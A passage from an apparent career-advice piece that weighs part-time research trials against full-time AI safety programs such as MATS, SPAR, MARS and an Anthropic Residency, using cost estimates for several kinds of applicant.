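| Same engineer, but thinks the work is very urgent | $40,000 | $30,000 | 57% |
| Engineer who can take unpaid leave | $11,000 | $6,000 | 69% |
| Recent graduate with no job to leave | $5,000 | $6,000 | Never |

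Unpaid leave changes the answer a great deal because the engineer can go back to the same job, so asking an employer for three months off could save more than a trial would. The graduate has so little to lose that even a perfectly accurate trial would be worth doing only if a bad fit were very likely.

Trials can also put off people who would have done well. A participant with a dull project or an absent mentor may wrongly conclude that they dislike research. Suppose this happens to one in ten people who would suit the work, and each would have valued the new career at $50,000 more than the old one. In the 40% case, that costs an average of $3,000 and reduces the benefit of the trial from $4,500 to $1,500.

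The example assumes that the full-time program would admit the engineer either way, which most applicants can't count on. Applicants without an offer can't make the wrong move, so a trial would have to help them mainly by improving their next application. If a place is worth $20,000 more to them than their current job, the trial would have to raise their chance of admission by almost 20 percentage points to cover its $3,900 cost. That is a large increase, given that even the raw gap between MATS applicants with and without a reference from a safety organization was only about 11 points. The trial is easier to justify if the same project helps with several programs, or if the person enjoys the work and wouldn't count all 130 hours as a cost.

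Most people can also apply to both formats at once. Applying to both SPAR and MATS took one applicant 31 hours, less than a quarter of the time a trial takes. Someone with two offers can then decide whether to try the work part-time first, and someone with only a part-time offer can take it without delaying anything.

### Programs that combine the two

MARS starts with a week in person, so participants can meet everyone before they continue remotely. The *Roadmap* describes this as good for making contacts. An employee could attend by taking a week's vacation, and so get some of the benefits of a residency without quitting their job.

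Under SPAR's older rules, a person could reach 40 hours a week by taking on two 20-hour projects. They would have no stipend and two teams to keep up with, so this would mainly suit someone with savings or a transition grant.

In late 2026, Anthropic opened the Anthropic Residency, a short paid trial, to professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into full-time work on AI safety. Applicants don't need a background in machine learning. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months and include a mentor, a computing budget and study time. Anthropic prefers residents to work in San Francisco but allows remote work, especially for the shorter placements. Applications for this round closed on November 22.

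The pay is equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year, or about $40,000 to $58,000 for six weeks. Few residents would lose much income by trying it, and a professor could fit a six-week placement into a summer. Six weeks at 40 hours a week is 240 hours, nearly twice the hours of a typical part-time trial. A remote placement would still leave open whether the person would move to San Francisco, which most of Anthropic's full-time research jobs require.
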